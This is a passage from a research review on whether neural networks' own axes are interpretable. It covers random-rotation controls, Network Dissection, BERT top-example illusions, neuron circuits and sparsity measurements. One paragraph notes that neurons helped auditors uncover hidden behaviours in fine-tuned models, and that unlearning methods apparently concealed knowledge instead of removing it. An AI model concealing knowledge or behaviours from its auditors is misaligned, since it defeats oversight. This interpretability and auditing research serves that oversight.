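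Guda reports that the predicted token's direction lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which activations vary most between prompts. This angle alone is not evidence of special structure, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from any given axis.

The interventions are more informative. Guda removed the prediction direction and sorted the remaining directions into groups by how much the activations varied along them. While ten models were writing text, Guda repeatedly applied a random rotation within one group, about 70% of the way through the network. Rotating the group with the most variation changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Rotating the next group first changed the text at token 5.6 on average. With a random 12-dimensional subspace,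 the first change came at token 23.

These groups differ in variance as well as in their place in the ordering, and scrambling higher-variance directions disturbs the activations more. The prediction direction may have little to do with the result, since it is almost perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance and removing it first should barely change them. Guda acknowledges that the random subspace is not a clean control and suggests repeating the geometric measurements with other tokens as the reference point. So far, the experiments show that high-variance directions matter for the next token, but not that the prediction gives the space a privileged structure.

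### Reading the signs of coordinates

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the strongest case for reading the residual stream in its standard coordinates. The method uses only the sign of each coordinate. To find a feature such as "animal", Nalagatla runs 50 animal words through the model, each on its own, and records the coordinates whose signs best separate these words from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token's score is the share of the recorded coordinates where its sign matches that of the animal words.

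In four language models, these scores identified 175 categories with an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993. AUC is the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The best single coordinate reached about 0.80 on average. In one model, trained linear probes beat the sign count by only 0.018. Reversing a feature's signs while the model was running lowered the scores of that category's tokens, whereas reversing the signs of the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. The intervention worked only when it changed at least 200 to 500 coordinates at once.

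These results show that the signs carry a lot of information, but not that the standard axes are special, because counting matching signs works in almost any basis. If the angle between two vectors is θ, they have the same sign along a random axis with probability 1 − θ/180°. Two vectors 60 degrees apart, for example, have the same sign on about two-thirds of the coordinates of a random basis, and with 900 coordinates the share will usually be within a few percentage points of that. The share of matching signs therefore estimates the angle between the vectors, which rotation preserves. Features in *Bag of Dims* often span hundreds of coordinates, as one would expect if each were a direction spread over many axes.

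Nalagatla compares the results with those from untrained models and from random sets of words. Both comparisons support the conclusion that training created the categories, but neither changes the basis. Nalagatla reports no test on rotated activations in the main text, and claims only that the standard basis is good enough for reading features, not that it is unique or best.

The test would have to account for the outliers. A coordinate that is very large on every input affects only one sign in the standard basis. After a random rotation, it adds a constant to every coordinate, which can give many of them the same sign on every input. The rotated signs would then do worse even if no feature lay along a standard axis. Subtracting each coordinate's average before the rotation would remove this advantage for the standard basis. The 0.80 for single coordinates would be the most useful score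 to compare, since the score for hundreds of coordinates together should be high in either basis.

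## Testing a feature reading against random directions

Kurtosis can show that some of a network's axes are unusual, but not that they match concepts a person would recognise. Suppose 60 of a layer's 100 coordinates each seem to match a concept. This supports reading single coordinates as features only if random directions match concepts less often. The *random-rotation control* measures how often random directions match concepts.

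### The procedure

1. Choose a score for single coordinates, and fix it and its thresholds before looking at any rotated data. It must be a score that rotation can change, so the accuracy of a linear probe on all coordinates won't do.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q. The usual way is to fill a square matrix A with independent Gaussian numbers and factor it as A = QR, where R has zeros below its diagonal. If R's diagonal entries are all positive, Q is equally likely to be any rotation. Software often returns some negative entries, and reversing the signs of the matching columns of Q corrects this.
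3. Multiply every activation vector by Q and score the new coordinates exactly as before.
4. Repeat with new matrices, and compare the original score with the scores from the random draws.

The comparison compensates for some faults in the score, because a lenient threshold or a long list of candidate concepts produces more chance matches for both sets of axes.

The rotation Q can be full or partial. Any rotation turns each of a set of separate planes by its own angle, and the partial rotation Qᵅ turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle. If the score falls steadily as α goes from 0 to 1, the result is unlikely to be due to the particular random rotation chosen.

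Rotating a copy of the activations after the nonlinearity changes only how the researcher reads the network. If the rotation comes before a ReLU, it also changes what the layer computes, so a lower score could mean that the rotation damaged the network.

Scale can bias the comparison, because a rotation preserves a vector's length but not the size of each coordinate. A single cutoff for all coordinates would favour whichever basis has the larger peaks. Researchers can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for each coordinate or by using correlations, which ignore scale. Very large activations can still distort the result. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token, because activations at those tokens were often orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results.

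The number of draws limits how strong the evidence from one network can be. If a network's own axes were no different from random ones, they would still beat all ten random draws one time in eleven. A test based on rank alone needs 19 draws to bring that chance down to 5%. Testing many networks also strengthens the evidence.

### Random directions that look meaningful

An early version of this control counted against treating single units as special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the images x that maximized ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the activation vector and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This product is the activation of unit i. They then repeated the search with a random vector v in place of eᵢ.

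In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were mostly 5s, 0s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Random directions also seemed as meaningful as single units in AlexNet, an image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues, who judged the images by eye, concluded that the activation space as a whole, rather than its individual units, holds most of the semantic information.

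### Scoring units against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced inspection by eye with a numerical score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels images with 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

A unit in a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which produces a map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the cutoff that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the regions above the cutoff. The unit's score for a concept, called *intersection over union*, is the number of pixels across the dataset that are both marked and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are marked, labelled with the concept,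 or both.

A unit counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04. If the marked region and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77/(2,000 − 77) is 0.04. A "lamp detector" can therefore miss more than 90% of the pixels that show lamps. An overlap of 77 pixels is still well above chance, because a random 0.5% of the dataset would include only about 5 of the concept's 1,000 pixels. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

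To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked human raters about the units in conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of places. Raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 activations at each position and counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector. The rotation reduced this count by 80%. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as α increased. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most directions match a concept equally well.

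The rotation keeps the information the classifier needs, because the rest of the network can undo it, just as a transformer block can undo a rotation of the residual stream. Let f be the part of the network up to conv5 and g the rest. Then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the same output on the rotated activations Qf(x) as g gives on f(x). Two networks can therefore classify equally well and have very different numbers of interpretable units.

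The proof shows that an equivalent second half exists, but not that training would find one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by retraining the last three layers of AlexNet from scratch, with and without a random rotation of their input. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on the objects in ImageNet, a large image dataset. Interpretability fell in both, and further in the network trained on places, which had more detectors to begin with.

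### Why the two tests disagree

Szegedy and colleagues also used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so a difference in training data probably doesn't explain why they found no advantage for single units. The difference in scoring is a more likely reason. A handful of top images shows only what activates a direction most strongly, whereas intersection over union also counts the places where the concept appears but the unit stays inactive.

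In an example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the two scores gave different results for the same direction. The rotated coordinate that best matched "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with heads across the whole dataset than the best single unit did.

Networks map similar inputs to nearby points, so the inputs furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood. These top examples therefore tend to share some property, even if the direction doesn't track that property among other inputs.

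Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how easily a direction's top examples can mislead. They took BERT's final hidden vector for a special token at the start of each sentence, and collected the ten sentences with the highest values on a coordinate or a random direction. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

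| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random selections rarely had any. But single coordinates did no better than random directions. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where no elementwise function fixes the axes, so the tie could mean either that the test is weak or that the axes are not special. The top examples alone are not enough to tell which.

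The apparent meanings also changed with the dataset. For coordinate 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across the four datasets in the study, the annotated coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

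Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy regions of BERT's activation space distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. The inputs that score highest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each dataset, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This check is needed even with the random-rotation control, because a coordinate could beat random directions on one dataset and still mean something else on another.

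### Removing the activation function

If elementwise functions make single units interpretable, the units' advantage over random directions should disappear in layers without such a function. Godfrey and colleagues, whose intertwiner groups describe the changes of basis that an activation function allows, tested this with the Network Dissection score on three image classifiers. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second, a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

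In the standard ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. Without the ReLU, it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function in the layer tested, it rose. The axes of these two networks therefore had no advantage over random directions, and far fewer of their units were interpretable in any basis.

The two ResNets are the better comparison, because ConvNeXt differs from them in many other ways. But the standard ResNet-50 used weights that others had trained, so the two ResNets may differ in more than the ReLU. The result agrees with Bird's finding that activations cluster around whichever directions the activation function uses.

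The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If its axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference on average, so a rise means the original axes match concepts less well than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise for layers inside the residual blocks of the ResNets.

One possible reason is how interpretable units are counted. Suppose a layer has a single axis that detects sky and has very large activations. After a rotation, that original direction contributes to every coordinate and may turn many of them into sky detectors. The share of interpretable units would rise even though the layer detects no new concepts. Counting distinct concepts, as Bau and colleagues did, guards against this.

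Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, also influences the axes, as the activation function does. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet considerably reduced the number of detectors. They suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily while it learns.

### Better than random, but not the best

A basis passes the control if its axes match concepts better than random directions do. This control is easy to pass, and other directions may match concepts better than the basis's axes do.

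In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with directions learned from the activations. They sorted activation vectors into groups with the K-means algorithm and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most, as measured by another image network. This score agreed reasonably well with human judgements for early layers, so they concentrated on an early ResNet-50 layer with 256 neurons.

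The learned directions scored higher than the neurons. They also scored higher in recordings from macaque visual cortex, including one set with 449 sites and 1,379 images, and in brain scans of people looking at photographs.

This score is based on top images, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that top-activating inputs gave misleading patterns in BERT. K-means may also have an advantage, because it groups inputs with similar activation vectors, and such inputs tend to look alike. Klindt and colleagues partly address the reliance on top images with another test, in which a program uses example images to predict which of two new images activates a direction more. The learned directions kept their lead when the images came from the middle of the activation range.

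The gap between neurons and learned directions already existed in untrained networks, so it doesn't show that training put features along the learned directions. Training did change what best predicted the directions' activations, from colour to the class of the object.

Human ratings give a similar result in newer networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged 640 visualisations per layer without knowing whether each showed a neuron or a dictionary feature from a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary features scored higher in every layer.

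In the most recent replication of the control, de Varda and colleagues (2026) measured both the gap between random axes and a network's own axes and the gap between its own axes and the best rotation. They studied the residual streams of 12 language models. For each target, such as a unit in another model or a rating of how pleasant a word is, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of inputs, then measured that correlation on another set so that a lucky match would not count as a success. They averaged the results over ten random rotations.

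| Target | Average fall in correlation after a full rotation | Cases with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses to sentences (two experiments) | 0.011 and 0.019 | 12 of 12 models in each |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
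| Ratings of words by the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words by emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The differences are small but consistent. For units of other models, the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. Most of this advantage develops during training. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the average gap grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match with each target. On new inputs, it beat the original axes for all 12 models on every target, and by a wide margin for the linguistic features and the units of other models. The search uses the target, an advantage that the original axes don't have. But one rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks together did about as well as separate ones, so the result doesn't depend on tailoring the axes to each task.

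A 2026 study by Khosla and others, cited by de Varda and colleagues, found that the axes of image and sound networks, and of the sensory areas of the brain, also match across systems better than random axes do. In that study, the original axes came much closer to the best rotation than they did in the language models. The same control could give a different result again for the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, because those neurons have an elementwise nonlinearity.

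### Whether the network relies on these axes

A coordinate can match a concept without affecting the network's output, so testing for an effect requires an intervention. The random-rotation control can also be used with interventions. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. To remove a random direction, they rotated the activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. For a direction q of length 1, this replaces the activation vector h with h − (qᵀh)q.

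The comparison is fair on average because a vector's squared coordinates add up to its squared length in any rotated basis. Removing each axis in turn therefore subtracts the same total squared length in the original basis and the rotated one.

Removing a unit had little effect on overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on single classes. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 types of places, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a random direction reduced accuracy on its worst-affected classes less than removing a unit did. It also reduced overall accuracy less, but the difference was tiny.

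So these networks rely on some of their units more than on random directions, at least for particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit shows how a trained network depends on it, but not whether the network had to learn that kind of unit to perform well. A comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggests that it didn't have to, because an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation was about as accurate as the original, even though removing any one of its units reduced accuracy on individual classes by less.

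## Using a language model's own neurons as the axes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed units from image networks. The closest counterparts in a language model are the neurons of its MLP blocks. These neurons are the simplest basis to choose because they are already part of the network and need no further training.

A neuron reads the residual stream to produce one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. The fixed vector is the neuron's column of the down matrix. A block with activations h₁, …, hₙ and columns w₁, …, wₙ adds

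h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

to the stream. A description of a neuron can therefore cover the inputs that make its activation large, the effect of its column on the rest of the network, or both. Most early work covered only the inputs.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Polysemantic neurons became famous in image networks, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls two results from 2023 that made language models look even harder to read. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used language models to describe neurons, and found only about 1.7% of the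 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated features, and suggested that further work on neurons would be wasted. If a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features together simply because they don't interfere, many groupings would work almost equally well, so we would learn little about the network from knowing which features share a neuron. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features first.

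The observation that a neuron can have several meanings is much older than this explanation. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists discussed such cells in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton and others were considering possible causes in artificial networks by the early 1980s.

An early comparison of bases, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), scored automatic descriptions of several kinds of direction in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Two classical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, found directions that scored no better than the neurons, except for about the first 30 principal components. Features learned by sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, scored better. Each learned feature also had a threshold that set its weak activations to zero, and the post notes that a fair comparison must give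 neurons and random directions thresholds too.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to judge a basis is to count how many of its coordinates a model needs for one task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by looking for *circuits*, small sets of connected units that account for a behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" the verb should agree with "secretaries", not "cars". For each of four sentence types, they chose the units using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

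To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average activation. They then measured m(C), the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. If M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit at its average, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the model's preference without the other units. *Completeness* uses the same formula but averages out the circuit's own units and leaves the others unchanged, so its ideal value is 0. A basis is sparse for this task if a few of its coordinates give a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

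Earlier circuit studies used the MLP block's output, the sum of all the hₖwₖ, as their neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations hₖ instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller, probably because the output is expressed in the residual stream's coordinates. A column of the down matrix usually has nonzero entries throughout, so a single active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates.

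This comparison resembles a random-rotation control because no elementwise function ties the output to particular axes. But the down matrix also compresses 14,336 activations into those 4,096 coordinates, so the control isn't strict. A strict control would require rotating the activations themselves and tracing the circuits again.

### How the attribution method changes the count

Switching off each neuron in turn would take too many runs, so Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with attribution methods, which estimate each unit's effect from gradients. Integrated Gradients, the usual choice, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. With ten steps, this took ten backward passes. The neuron circuits it found were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

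RelP, the alternative, requires one backward pass. It holds parts of the calculation fixed at their values for the current input, including the attention weights and the RMSNorm scaling factor. It also treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant. The remaining calculation consists of weighted sums and, in each gated neuron, a product of two numbers.

When two numbers are multiplied together, crediting each one with its value times its gradient counts their product twice. For example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6, but the credits are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so the credits add up to 6.

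With RelP, the neuron circuits became about as sparse as the SAE circuits. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units. RelP only selected the neurons, and the final tests ran on the original model, so its approximations could not inflate the scores. Evidently, a basis can look less sparse than it is when the attribution method picks the wrong coordinates.

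In the test, SAE circuits could include, as an extra unit, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This helped them, although nobody can interpret that unit. Neuron circuits did not need it because using neurons leaves no reconstruction error. However, the connections between neurons were less compact. Among the top 1,000 neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

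A sparse circuit can still consist of neurons that can't be interpreted, so Arora and colleagues also examined what the neurons represented. They asked the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. They picked 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions, and these formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study of another model had found the same six groups using learned features.

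Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that single neurons can have readable effects. However, the 23 neurons are under a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

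### One main job per pole

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in modern networks have one recognisable job. The estimate counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two *poles*. In a gated neuron, activations of either sign can be large, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions along the same column. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

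Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles had a single function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have a single function in only about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated functions, one for positive activations and one for negative. A comparison with random directions would have to split those directions into poles too.

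Cammarata thinks much of what looks like polysemanticity arises because a neuron starts detecting related things as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think "diy" and other words with "iy" were an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata also disputes the original evidence from image networks. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with later neurons recovering the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

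InceptionV1, an image network, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. With architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several more specific ones.

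This result seriously challenges the argument that polysemantic neurons must result from a shortage of neurons. If a shortage forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures. The result doesn't rule out superposition in language models, where a layer could represent some features as combinations of neurons even if each neuron also has an interpretable role.

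### Weak activations and precise descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the technical case for Cammarata's position. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits its MLP blocks into many small ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

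They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, calling each group a *mode*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a much larger effect than the others. Some were more mixed, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "Tornado".

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

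- Given only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations, predicted token by token from the description, replaced the real ones where the neuron fired strongly. They recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- From the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

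The simulation is more demanding than the 95% test because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, accurately enough for the rest of the network to use the result. Random text is easy to distinguish from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, so a description that says only "Colorado" would usually pass the 95% test, even if the neuron fired on just one kind of sentence about Colorado. A harder test would use passages on the same topic that don't activate the neuron.

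Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their headline figures cover only neurons. How strongly those figures support the neuron basis depends on how random directions would score on the same tests.

A rough calculation suggests that the 92.2% figure is specific to the neuron axes. Coordinates in a random basis tend to look Gaussian, as the rotated MLP activations of Llama-3.2-3B did. The largest 7.8% of Gaussian entries hold about 38% of a vector's squared length, so keeping only those entries would discard about 62% of it and probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. However, heavy-tailed activations alone could produce the figure, regardless of what the neurons represent.

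The 95% figure is harder to interpret without a baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for most random directions in BERT also shared a pattern, and a good description of that pattern might distinguish those sentences from random text. The same risk applies to any method that starts by describing top examples, including the automatic scoring that led researchers to turn away from neurons in 2023.

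### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can look polysemantic from the inputs that activate it and still have only one effect, because inputs that seem unrelated can need the same output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found an example in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

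Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme at Anthropic, used this approach to revisit three objections to using neurons as axes. In response to the objection that neurons mix concepts, they report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes individual uses of a neuron, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 10% of poles have no single main function.

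Another objection was that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The remaining objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

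The choice of basis matters a great deal for a neuron's output. Let W be the down matrix and h the vector of activations. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

Wh = (WQ)(Qᵀh),

so the rotated activations Qᵀh have the columns of WQ as their output vectors. Each of these is a weighted sum of all the original columns. If every neuron added exactly one concept, a random direction would add thousands at once, and its output vector would probably be unreadable. Readable columns would thus be good evidence for the neuron axes, provided that the method for reading them doesn't also find plausible concepts in random mixtures.

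In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and their output vectors. Neither method needed labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

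The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that others had fine-tuned. In models that were supposed to have unlearned hazardous knowledge, the neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

These are practical reasons to try neurons first, but they are weaker evidence about features, since a direction can be useful without being one of the network's own units. Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than the chosen neurons did, which suggests that some relevant information was spread over directions those neurons didn't capture.

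### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they send every token through all of each MLP block. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

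| Dense family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Larger models are therefore sparser relative to their size, but researchers have more activations to explain on each token.

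These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, because a small number of neurons can explain one contrast between two words even when fully explaining the same token would take hundreds of thousands. Choosing between "is" and "are" depends on one property of the sentence, whereas a model's full prediction depends on grammar, topic, style and much else.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the 92.2% figure. Besides the experts that the router selects, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left its neurons untouched. Once those neurons count as kept, the model retains about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all active neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

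In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron receives only the tokens routed to its expert. If those tokens are similar, its strongest activations will fall on a few distinct tokens almost regardless of what it computes. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with K-means groups of similar tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so the grouping accounted for much of their selectivity.

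This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its routing depends much less on which token is being processed. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model. Measuring random directions on the same narrow sets of tokens would show how much of the selectivity is specific to the neuron axes.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on two choices a researcher makes. One is how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. In samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

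It can also be unclear whether a neuron has one function or two related ones. The Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", which the automatic tool missed because it used only earlier text. The neuron could be described as having one function, responding to ships, or two, responding to the historical event and activating before the word "boat". Cammarata considers such differences less important than whether the things that share a neuron are related at all.

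*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a less favourable estimate, based on 100 random neurons per model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the examples that activated it most, then used the description to sort ten passages where the neuron fired from ten where it didn't. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. A model trained to keep only its most active neurons scored 0.866, 43% more than an ordinary dense model with the same loss, so the ordinary model scored about 0.61.

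The describer may explain part of the gap between 0.61 and the 95% of Tigges and colleagues, since an agent that runs experiments should write better descriptions than a small model that reads top examples. The models also differ, and *Sparse Transformer* sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so passages with moderately strong activations could also appear. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular neuron is readable will get different answers from the two tests.

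The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues that explaining familiar text is the easy part, and that safety researchers need explanations that hold in unexpected situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is reasonable, since the apparent meanings of BERT's coordinates changed with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues did have a model write passages that go beyond ordinary text, but these test whether a description can be used to find strong activations, not whether it covers all of them.

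### Where there are no neurons to read

The neuron basis covers only the hidden layers of the MLP blocks, but some papers call the residual stream's coordinates neurons. De Varda and colleagues do this, so we can infer little about MLP neurons from the small advantage over random axes that they found. We can infer equally little about single coordinates of the stream from the sparse circuits of Arora and colleagues, which consist of MLP neurons.

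de Varda and colleagues distinguish axes that recur in independently trained models from axes that match a human concept. Recurrence in the residual stream was limited even under favourable conditions. Two copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.30 between matched coordinates, barely above the 0.27 for all pairs of models. Rotation reduced the match by about as much for the two copies as for the other pairs.

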